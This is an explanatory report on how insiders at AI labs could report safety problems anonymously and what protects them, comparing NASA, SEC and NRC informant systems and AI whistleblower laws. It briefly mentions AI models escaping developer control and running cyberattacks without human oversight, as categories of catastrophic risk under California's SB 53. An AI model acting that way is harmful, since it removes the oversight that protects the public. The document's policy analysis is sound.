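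Agrikola and colleagues also found a way to make the search take more computation. Their design spreads the message so thinly that in a chat of 1,000 rounds, each of the sender's messages raises the chance of a correct extraction by only 0.05 percentage points. Detecting this difference takes about a million steps, or 1,000 for each round of the chat, which an AI lab could easily run. The design also depends on an idealised way of scrambling a program so that people can run it but learn nothing about how it works. The researchers call their study purely theoretical, with no immediate practical relevance.

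They left open whether a system could offer weaker but still useful anonymity against an investigator with much more computing power than the people in the chat. Quach, Tyner and Wichs (2023) proved in *Lower Bounds on Anonymous Whistleblowing* that no system can. Even against an investigator with about the same computing power, no system can do much better than the 2022 design.

These results don't apply to SecureDrop or CoverDrop, because Tor's relays or the newspaper's servers mix the source's traffic with other people's. The source has to trust the operators of those machines not to collude. If every message an engineer sends carries their name, better mathematics can't remove the need for that trust.

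### False and mistaken reports

A false report can harm the people and companies it names. The Reddit post didn't name the delivery company, but DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, still responded in public. Fortune (2026) reported that he condemned the alleged practice and said he would fire anyone who thought it acceptable. A lab manager accused of hiding a test result could lose a promotion during an investigation without ever learning who the accuser was or being able to question them.

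Someone who has been lied about may want to sue. The company Zuru said anonymous reviews on Glassdoor, a site where staff rate their employers, were false and had cost it money. SHRM's *Glassdoor Ordered to Out Anonymous Users* reports that a court ordered the site to identify the reviewers so Zuru could sue for defamation in New Zealand. The order did not establish that the reviews were false. If the reviewers had used ring signatures and Tor, Glassdoor might have had no names to give, which would have protected the reviewers whether or not they were lying.

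An honest insider can also be mistaken, since managers may have had a good reason to leave the result out. Recipients can reduce this risk by asking what the engineer saw, heard from others and inferred, and by getting the managers' explanation before publishing or penalising anyone.

Proof of employment does nothing to rule out such mistakes. As an invented example, suppose outsiders made up half of a regulator's anonymous reports about labs, and 60% of the reports from real insiders are correct. An unproven report then has a 30% chance of being correct. Proof that the author works at the lab raises this to 60%, and only evidence about the test itself can raise it further. In practice, companies' own investigators confirm only somewhat more than a third of anonymous tip-line reports.

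*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that misjudging reports does lasting damage, because labs have less reason to behave well if a regulator punishes them over false reports, and people stop reporting if it ignores true ones. Sorting reports properly takes staff, and critics say that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has only 30 to 50 people for tens of thousands of tips a year. With 40 people and 20,000 tips, each person would have to assess 500 a year, or about two every working day.

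A regulator could save time by reading reports with proof of employment first. It shouldn't reject the rest, because a contractor or outside red-teamer may have seen the test without having a company email address.

How the regulator records a report it can't confirm can also affect whether it believes the next one. Under the NRC's procedure, inspectors can close a case when they don't have enough information. But POGO, an American watchdog group, told the NRC it had heard of cases where the agency used an earlier unconfirmed allegation to discredit a new one, even when the new reporter had different information. If the first report about the missing test was too vague to confirm, the regulator could use it to discredit a second reader who came forward with the test's date and results.

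## How do aviation, finance and nuclear regulators protect informants?

A recipient who wants to ask follow-up questions, pay a reward or rule out a hoax often needs to know who sent the report. Three American systems handle this differently. NASA takes a pilot's name and later returns it, the financial regulator lets the informant's lawyer hold the name, and the nuclear regulator keeps it in a restricted file.

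### Pilots report to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who notices them. It was set up after a 1974 airline crash, when investigators found that different parts of the industry were not sharing information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association.

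The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licences would discourage people from reporting to it. It therefore asked NASA, which researches aviation but can't punish pilots, to receive the reports.

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and descends 500 feet too low. The pilot describes the mistake on a NASA form, which has a separate strip for a name and contact details. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what happens next:

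1. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they send it to the authorities with the name still on it.
2. If they need to know more, they use the strip to contact the pilot.
3. They delete everything that could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report. NASA (2021) says this includes the names of companies.
4. They stamp the strip with the time and return it to the pilot without keeping a copy.

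NASA then destroys the original report, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod. The pilot therefore has confidentiality at first and anonymity later. A hacker could steal the pilot's name while NASA has the strip, but afterwards NASA has no name that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports, and a federal regulation forbids it to use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. It can still act if it learns about the low descent some other way, for example from radar. The pilot can then show the stamped strip as proof of having reported the mistake. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

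- the violation was not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The pilot gives up anonymity only after the FAA has begun investigating them. The strip protects only the person named on it, so a co-pilot has to file a separate report. Gilbert (2007) notes in *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the separate report also gives NASA a second account of the same event.

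### Two million reports

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says the system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023, for a total of 106,087 that year. *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, now puts the figure at more than 10,000 a month and the total since the system began at over 2.3 million. AOPA says that pilots often file a report to qualify for the waiver, and filing online is easy, so the increase doesn't mean that flying has become more dangerous.

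The director of ASRS said in 2012 that the system had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in 36 years and a million reports (Wood, 2012, *ASRS marks 1 million reports*). The FAA said in 2021 that there had still been no breach. Both statements come from agencies that run the programme, but they are believable because NASA keeps names only briefly, and any pilot the FAA punished because of a report would have had good reason to complain publicly.

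NASA also receives reports from railway workers under a similar arrangement. NASA says both groups trust it because it is neither their employer nor their regulator.

The system is much less useful to someone whose employer is the problem, because it mainly protects people from FAA punishment for their own honest mistakes. John Barnett, who raised safety concerns at the aircraft maker Boeing, had to rely on a separate law against retaliation. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), the government took nearly four years to investigate his complaint. Another three years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath, and he died by suicide on the third day of questioning.

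After the death of another Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, ten more employees went public. Wilson and colleagues argue that Boeing could more easily dismiss these employees' concerns one at a time because they did not know about one another. Several of these researchers work for organisations that support whistleblowers, and they were arguing for a new law. Still, the case shows that a very good system for reporting mistakes can exist alongside poor protection for people who accuse their employer.

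### Anonymous behind a lawyer

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose information helps it punish financial misconduct. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for them. The lawyer checks who they are, keeps a signed copy of the form and passes on the SEC's questions. An anonymous whistleblower therefore has to trust only the lawyer, who has a professional duty to keep their identity secret.

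A whistleblower must give the SEC their name before it pays a reward, so that it can check whether they qualify. From then on, the SEC knows who they are but keeps their identity confidential. It removes names from the orders it publishes and describes cases vaguely. For example, the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) says that one group of whistleblowers shared more than $4.5 million for exposing their employer's false statements about an investment project, but does not name the employer.

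The reward is between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects, and is available only when the penalties exceed $1 million. When the largest possible reward is $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, provided the whistleblower was not involved in the misconduct, did not delay reporting unreasonably and did not interfere with the company's own reporting system. The money comes from a fund made up of penalties, so neither investors who lost money nor taxpayers pay for it.

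| Financial year | Total rewards | People rewarded | Tips received | Tips from two prolific people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over $255 million | 47 | About 25,000 | About 14,000 |
| 2025 | Over $60 million | 48 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 |

The 2024 reward figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and the 2024 tip figures come from *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, a note by the law firm Carlton Fields. The drop in rewards is weak evidence about the quality of the tips, because one very large case can account for much of a year's total. Excluding tips from the two prolific people, the number of tips rose from about 11,000 to 15,000.

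Most people who claim a reward from the SEC don't get one. In 2025 the SEC rewarded 48 people and turned down 275, often because their information was not original or had not helped the case. It reduced eight rewards because the whistleblower had waited too long, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. One person saved investigators a lot of time but received nothing, because the SEC had not collected any money from the wrongdoers.

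The SEC may pay more to whistleblowers who first reported the problem inside their company. This gives companies a chance to fix problems, but it also encourages whistleblowers to reveal themselves to their employer before going to the regulator. Some whistleblowers the SEC rewarded in 2025 had suffered hardship because they reported.

Careless handling of evidence can also expose a source. In 2012 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an SEC lawyer had shown a whistleblower's notebook to an executive of a trading firm, who recognised the handwriting. Reporting through a lawyer would have prevented this only if the lawyer had given the SEC a typed copy instead of the notebook.

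AI lab staff can use the programme only if the danger they report involves a breach of securities law, such as misleading investors about safety. An engineer who knows that a model can plan cyberattacks cannot use it if the lab told its investors the truth.

### How the nuclear regulator guards a name

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to limit who sees a reporter's name. Unlike NASA, it doesn't give the name back, because it may need to question the reporter for months. The agency explains in a policy paper that some people will come forward only if they are confident that it will protect their identity (NRC, 1996).

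Suppose a technician at a nuclear plant phones the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to say that a manager faked a valve test. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) tells the employee who takes the call to write down the concern, send it to an allegation coordinator within five days and then keep no copy. The coordinator gives the case a number and opens a file that staff can find only by that number. The file's name must not contain anything that identifies the technician.

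A review board normally meets within 30 days to decide how to check the claim. Its members generally don't use the technician's name, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*. Where practical, the coordinator also removes the name from documents before passing them to other staff.

*Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, says that the inspectors who investigate an allegation would not know who made it. The NRC's own rules are slightly looser and let managers give the assigned inspectors the name if they need it for their work. Other inspectors may hear about the allegation but not who made it.

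If the technician is still too frightened to talk, the agency can offer a written confidentiality agreement. Staff may then write to the technician in plain envelopes without a government return address and visit in a rental car, so that neighbours and colleagues are less likely to notice the contact with the agency.

Callers who withhold their names from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not be fully anonymous, because staff should record the caller's number if the phone system displays it. Staff tell the caller they have recorded it only after the caller has declined to give contact details. The agency also doesn't accept information off the record. A careful caller could hide their number and agree on a code word with the agency, so they can ask about the case later without giving a name.

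### When the NRC gives the name away

The NRC tells reporters from the start that it can't always keep their names secret. It may disclose a name:

- to deal with an urgent threat to public safety;
- because a court, Congress, another government agency or freedom-of-information law requires it;
- to support a hearing about penalties;
- to investigate deliberate wrongdoing; or
- because the reporter has done something that defeats the purpose of secrecy, such as going public.

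People with a confidentiality agreement have more protection. In an urgent safety case, for example, the NRC can name them only with their consent or by a decision of the commissioners who run the agency. If a court orders the NRC to name them, the agency will try to limit who learns their names.

The NRC says it can't investigate retaliation without telling the company who the reporter is, so it normally doesn't investigate if the reporter wants to stay anonymous. The technician can therefore complain about the valve without the company learning their name, but would have to let the NRC disclose it for the agency to investigate a dismissal.

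The NRC also often asks the company to investigate an allegation. Its letter leaves out the reporter's name but includes an allegation number, so the company learns that someone complained. In 2009 POGO urged the agency to send companies as few allegations as possible, instead of as many as possible. Under the 2024 rules, staff are still supposed to request information from the company "whenever possible and appropriate".

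The NRC makes exceptions if the letter would expose the reporter, or if the allegation concerns the senior managers who would receive it. Both exceptions would cover the AI engineer's missing test result. But in an urgent safety case it will normally contact the company anyway, which may leave the people who report the most serious dangers with the least protection.

These rules describe what staff should do, but not how often they fail. If the agency wrongly releases the name of someone with a confidentiality agreement, a senior official must find out why and prevent it from happening again. Publishing a yearly count of such mistakes would let workers judge how reliable the promise of confidentiality is.

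| System | Who learns the name | What could reveal it | What the reporter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | NASA staff, until they return the strip | A report about a crime or accident | Usually no fine or suspension for an honest mistake |
| SEC, through a lawyer | The lawyer, and the SEC before it pays | A court case, or careless use of evidence | 10–30% of the money collected |
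| NRC | The coordinator and staff who need it | The legal and safety exceptions above | A review, usually within six months if the issue is simple |

### Separating the name from the report

NASA and the NRC both separate the reporter's name from the report, but the NRC has to be able to reconnect them. An identity vault can do this in software. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for AI agents that report on their makers. A pseudonym replaces the reporter's name in the case file, and a separate vault records which pseudonym belongs to whom. Only designated investigators can open the vault, and it logs every time they do. A regulator could use the same design for people.

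The engineer might appear in the case file as "Reporter 41". An inspector could then read the whole file without learning the engineer's name. If the name leaked, the log would show who had looked it up, but the log is useful only if someone other than the investigators checks it. A regulator could also use secret sharing to split the vault's key between two officials, so that neither could open the vault alone.

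The vault protects only the name, so the coordinator would also have to remove identifying details from the text and keep the original in the vault.

British law requires police to assign one officer to deal with an informant from day to day and another to supervise, and it restricts records of the informant's identity to people who need them. The supervisor is there partly because a handler may be corrupt. In 2008 a Florida jury convicted John Connolly, a former FBI agent, of second-degree murder over the 1982 killing of a business associate of Boston gangsters. Connolly had warned the gang that the man might implicate them.

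Many newsrooms similarly require at least one editor to know who an anonymous source is. The editor can stop a reporter from relying on a bad source or inventing one, but is also one more person whom a court could question.

Hiding the reason for an inspection is an even older practice. The International Labour Organization's *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* (1947) requires workplace inspectors to keep the source of a complaint confidential and to give the employer no hint that a complaint led to the visit. By 2016, 145 countries had ratified the convention, though each may make exceptions in its own law. The NRC follows the same principle when it tests allegations during routine inspections.

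### One team instead of thousands of cockpits

Thousands of crews could have written the report about the low descent. NASA can remove the airline and the date, and other pilots can still learn from the mistake. If NASA removed the same kind of detail from the engineer's report, it might read "a company left a failed cyberattack test out of a safety summary". Only a few companies publish such summaries, and the managers who left out the test would recognise their own case. A regulator would also need to know which company was involved before it could act.

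The number of reports also affects how easily a reporter can be identified. At the rate typical of corporate tip lines, five labs with 2,000 staff each might produce 10 to 15 reports about AI safety a year. NASA now receives that many in about 15 minutes of the working day. An independent body could collect reports from all the labs and publish a lesson only after several labs had made the same mistake, such as leaving agents unmonitored during tests. This would work for common errors but would be too slow for a dangerous model that a lab planned to release next week.

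The FAA's waiver is valuable because pilots need a licence and the FAA can suspend it. AI engineers don't need a licence, so a regulator has no similar penalty to waive. Most of them probably fear their employer more than any regulator. A lab could promise not to punish staff who promptly reported their own honest mistakes. This might bring in reports from engineers who had forgotten to switch on a monitor, but it would do little for someone reporting a manager's decision to hide a result.

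The NRC's methods fit that case better, because its investigators can ask the reporter further questions and demand records from the company. But these methods require enough staff for one person to know the reporter's name and another to visit the plant. Three officials receive all reports made through the European AI Office's tool. If one of them also had to question the lab because nobody else understood the subject, the official could reveal who the reporter was by asking a question that was too well informed.

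The NRC also has inspectors assigned to particular plants, so a visit needn't suggest that anyone has complained. An AI regulator would need to visit labs routinely too, so that an inspection prompted by a tip would look like any other.

Reporting through a lawyer requires the least change. It works for a single reporter, and the lawyer can remove identifying details before anything reaches the regulator. However, the lab would still have its list of twelve readers.

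Rewards would be harder to copy. Suppose the engineer stood to lose $3 million in equity, and a new AI law offered the SEC's percentages. The lab would have to pay a penalty of at least $10 million before even the maximum reward covered the loss, and the engineer might wait years for the money. If the regulator acted on the warning quickly enough to stop an unsafe release, there might be no penalty and so no reward. Paying for useful safety information whether or not the lab was fined would avoid this, but someone would have to fund the rewards and decide what each warning was worth.

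## What does the law do for an AI insider who is identified?

If the lab works out that the engineer reported the missing test result, Tor and sealed deposits can no longer help, and the engineer has to rely on laws against retaliation. These laws rarely stop a company from dismissing someone, but they let the person sue or complain to a government agency afterwards, usually to get compensation or reinstatement.

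No general US federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has instead passed separate laws for industries such as railways and food processing, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI. By August 2026, Congress had not passed one for AI. State law therefore matters most, especially in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters.

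### What the engineer would have to prove

The engineer would have to show that the law covers their job, the problem they reported and whoever they reported it to, and that the lab punished them for reporting it.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier AI, makes it easier for employees to prove that a lab punished them for reporting. Under the text published by FindLaw, the employee has to show that the report was more likely than not "a contributing factor" in the punishment, even if it wasn't the main reason. The lab then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report.

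Employers can usually give another reason for dismissing someone who raised concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive who lost her job at OpenAI in January 2026, a few weeks after she opposed a product launch and warned of risks to children. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

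Another California law treats punishment within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of a federal bill of that name, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that Congress should copy this rule.

### When the lab says it didn't know

Anonymity makes a retaliation claim harder to win. To retaliate against someone for a report, a manager must at least suspect that they made it. The better an engineer hides their identity, the more easily the lab can say that it dismissed them for poor work without suspecting they had reported anything.

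Even good practice by the employer can have this effect. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, advises companies that investigators who know a reporter's name should not share it, to limit the risk of retaliation. If the investigators follow this advice, a manager who later dismisses the engineer may be able to truthfully deny knowing that the engineer made the report.

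A hidden reporter therefore needs dated proof that they made the report. The login to a tip line's mailbox, a date-stamped deposit with Psst, or a signed copy held by a lawyer would provide it. The lawyer's copy is safest, because a colleague could find the login.

Dated proof shows that the report came before the dismissal, but not that the lab knew who wrote it. To prove that the lab knew, the engineer's lawyer could ask a court to order the lab to hand over its internal messages and security records. If someone had searched the access logs for everyone who opened the test report, then asked about the engineer by name, that would be evidence that the lab suspected the engineer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid such a search.

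The engineer could also tell the lab in writing that they made the report, so that the lab could not deny knowing this when it made later decisions about them. This makes sense only if the lab has probably identified the engineer already. If it still suspects all twelve readers equally, the engineer would be revealing their identity needlessly.

Sometimes a lab punishes an employee who disclosed nothing. SB 53 may not protect that employee, because it bans retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" information. California's older whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, also covers people the employer wrongly believes made a report, but only if the supposed report was about a breach of the law. Wilson and colleagues recommend protecting anyone an employer perceives as a whistleblower.

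Making a claim ends the engineer's anonymity in any case, because the lab has to know whose dismissal it is defending.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. In January 2026 LawAI could publicly identify only OpenAI and xAI as above the training threshold. Of those two, it could identify only OpenAI as above the revenue threshold. Labs often keep their training figures secret, so some employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

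#### Who can report what

The law gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include theft of model weights that leads to injury or property damage, and loss of control over a model that injures someone. A court may have to decide who counts as a covered employee. LawAI says the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team.

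Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public even if the lab has broken no law. But the danger has to come from a catastrophic risk. As Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets out, this means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

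- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's test result may therefore fall outside the law. If a criminal tells the model to attack a hospital's computers, a human has directed the attack, and LawAI reads the definition as excluding such attacks however much harm they do. LawAI also warns that staff will struggle to calculate whether a new kind of risk could reach the threshold, and may stay silent because they are unsure.

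The engineer would do better to report a breach of SB 53 itself. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who does this, not only covered employees. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains that the framework's commitments are legally binding. If the lab promised the cyberattack test in its framework, dropping the test could be a breach, and so could making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risks. The engineer would need only reasonable cause to believe that the lab had broken the law, so an honest and sensible mistake would not remove the protection.

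Labs often pay safety staff to report dangers. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that an employer may say these staff were "merely doing their job" and were not whistleblowers. Section 1102.5 rules out this defence for reports of lawbreaking, but SB 53 has no such wording for reports of dangers that break no law.

#### Where they can report it

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI doubts that a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Staff can report a breach of the law to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' own incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't protect them if the danger they report there breaks no law. It doesn't protect disclosures to the press either.

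Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and what they have done in response. They must also share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused in the report.

The monthly updates give the engineer a series of dated messages, which could later help in court. The quarterly briefings make it harder for a compliance officer to suppress a report, but they also show it to more people who might recognise its author. The risk is greater if the lab lets only covered employees use the channel, since every report then comes from a small, known group.

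Using the channel also doesn't guarantee protection. LawAI notes that an employee may file a report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation only protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

#### What an employee can win

An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. While the case continues, an employee can also ask the court for a temporary order against the lab, and the judge must consider whether the lab's conduct would frighten other staff into silence. Such an order could help an engineer who can't afford to spend years without a salary.

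LawAI puts the state's own penalty at no more than $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. Before the bill passed, legislators cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a provision on outside audits, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740, is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. They can report a breach of the law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and LawAI says a serious danger to even one person can qualify. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress. Danger from a criminal's use of the model would count too, since section 740 doesn't limit how the danger can arise.

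But people must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body. There are exceptions, for example if the danger is imminent or the employee reasonably expects a supervisor to destroy evidence. An engineer who wants to go straight to the authorities should ask a lawyer whether an exception applies.

Illinois's governor signed the state's own frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises it). Its whistleblower section is almost a copy of California's, with the same covered employees, catastrophic threshold and anonymous channel, but it adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients.

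Illinois's copy of the California law leaves out the rules on how an employee proves retaliation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* doesn't list retaliation among the breaches that carry a fine, and it creates no right to sue. An employee would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the new law amends that act to cover good-faith reports of violations of the new law.

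That general law may be more useful. LawAI says the law protects any employee in Illinois who reports a "substantial and specific danger" in good faith, with no minimum number of deaths. There will also be fewer breaches of SB 315 to report in the first year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits start only in January 2028.

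### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, through the national laws that implement the directive. It covers employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and suppliers' staff. It also covers colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in the reporter's place. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

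If an employer later identifies an anonymous reporter and retaliates, the directive gives the reporter the same protection as someone who gave their name. The reporter has to show that they made the report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal, so they need dated proof of the report. The law then presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had other good reasons. A lab that said it never knew who made the report would therefore need evidence of that.

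People can report to their employer or go straight to an authority such as the European AI Office. They can also go public if the authority fails to take appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

The main limit is that the report must concern a breach of the AI Act or another EU law that the directive covers. This may be less restrictive than it sounds, because the Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and hiding a failed cyberattack test could breach that duty. The protection mostly helps people who work under the law of an EU country, such as staff at Mistral in Paris.

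### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report:

- a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology;
- a breach of federal law connected with AI; or
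- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

An insider could report to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were right.

This would cover the engineer better than SB 53 does, because the danger need not be catastrophic and a human could be directing the attack. But Gitau and colleagues object to the requirement that the lab failed to respond appropriately to the danger. The lab could cite the safeguards it had added as its response, and the engineer would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the safeguards were inadequate. Gitau and colleagues work for organisations that support whistleblowers and want the bill to pass, but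 they say no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement.

An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, which would notify the employer. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

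Much of an AI engineer's income comes as equity, which the bill doesn't mention. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court left out equity, double pay for one lost year would be about $480,000 to $620,000. An engineer who had also lost $3 million in equity would still be far worse off. A court might well include equity, but past rulings conflict, and an engineer can't know before reporting whether it would. The bill also does nothing for foreign staff who could lose their visas along with their jobs.

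In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to POGO, the Senate's attempt to take up its version of the bill then failed on a 50–46 vote, so the amendment never got a floor vote. By 18 September, the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text from the bill the House had passed and the Senate committee's draft. The amendment could survive only if the negotiators added its wording.

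The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal and say the Great American AI Act shares its good features, such as protecting reports made both inside and outside the company, only "to an extent".

Other AI bills could help whistleblowers indirectly. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the act to include rules on containing AI models. If Congress passed both those rules and Grassley's bill, an engineer who saw a lab break the rules could report a breach of federal law without having to argue about how dangerous it was.

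| Law or bill | Which insiders | Which problems | Which recipients | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | In force |
| California section 1102.5 | All employees | Breaches of any law | Government agencies, managers, some colleagues | In force |
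| New York section 740 | Employees, former employees, contractors | Breaches of law and substantial, specific dangers | Supervisors and public bodies | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 315 | As in SB 53, plus the state emergency agency | From January 2027 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Most people with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and some other EU laws | Employers, authorities and, in some cases, the public | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |
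| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, current or former | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and substantial, specific dangers | Federal agencies, Congress, managers, some colleagues | Proposed |

### Telling a private safety group

An engineer who took the missing test result to METR or Redwood Research would have little legal protection. None of the American laws and bills in the table covers disclosures to private organisations. The EU directive covers disclosures to the public in some circumstances, but a confidential conversation with an evaluator isn't clearly public.

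After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, Nolan quoted Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, as saying that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that in his opinion there "probably shouldn't be" one. Bullock added that this didn't make the dismissals right, and he withheld judgement on them.

LawAI had earlier described the dangers of protecting too many disclosures. Secrets could reach competitors, and a public account of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. Disclosing to a nonprofit is riskier than disclosing to a government office, which can have secure systems and legal duties of secrecy, because anyone can found a nonprofit and call it a safety group.

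Gitau and colleagues argue that the law should protect people who go public as a last resort. The protection would apply if earlier reports had not led to adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably expected official channels to be useless or to lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Disclosures of classified information would remain unprotected. They see this as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could work freely as long as their staff could raise the alarm.

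Much depends on whether officials can act on a report. LawAI says that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger is legal, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change what it is doing, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. SB 53 may therefore protect an engineer who reports to officials who can't act. METR would understand the test, but it can't compel the lab to do anything either.

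A legislature could protect disclosures to a short list of approved organisations with secure systems and a duty of confidentiality. Britain already does this for child welfare, where workers can report concerns to the NSPCC, a children's charity. A similar list for AI would address most of LawAI's worries about secrets, though someone would have to decide which safety groups belonged on it.

### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

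A test result can be a trade secret, information that is valuable because a company keeps it secret. Employees who wrongly disclose one can be sued or criminally charged.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The engineer can show a lawyer the test result if they suspect the lab broke the law by hiding it. If they think the lab acted legally but dangerously, the immunity doesn't clearly apply, even though SB 53 might protect their job. The act also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the document.

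An early draft of SB 53 banned only company rules and policies that stopped staff from reporting, and LawAI warned that the ban might not cover confidentiality agreements with individual employees. The final law also bans contracts that prevent a protected report, but a lab can still use a contract to forbid staff from telling a journalist or a private evaluator about the test.

The threat of enforcement can be enough to silence people, as with OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign it, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Grassley's bill would stop employees from signing away their rights, but Gitau and colleagues want it to also ban agreements that could discourage reporting, as American financial regulation already does.

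### Contractors and outside red-teamers

The early draft of SB 53 also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, which LawAI called close to ideal. The final law covers only employees. The draft's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

A contractor who has worked full-time for one lab for years could still argue in court that they are really an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) also notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies responsible as joint employers. This might help a tester who is paid by an agency but supervised by a lab.

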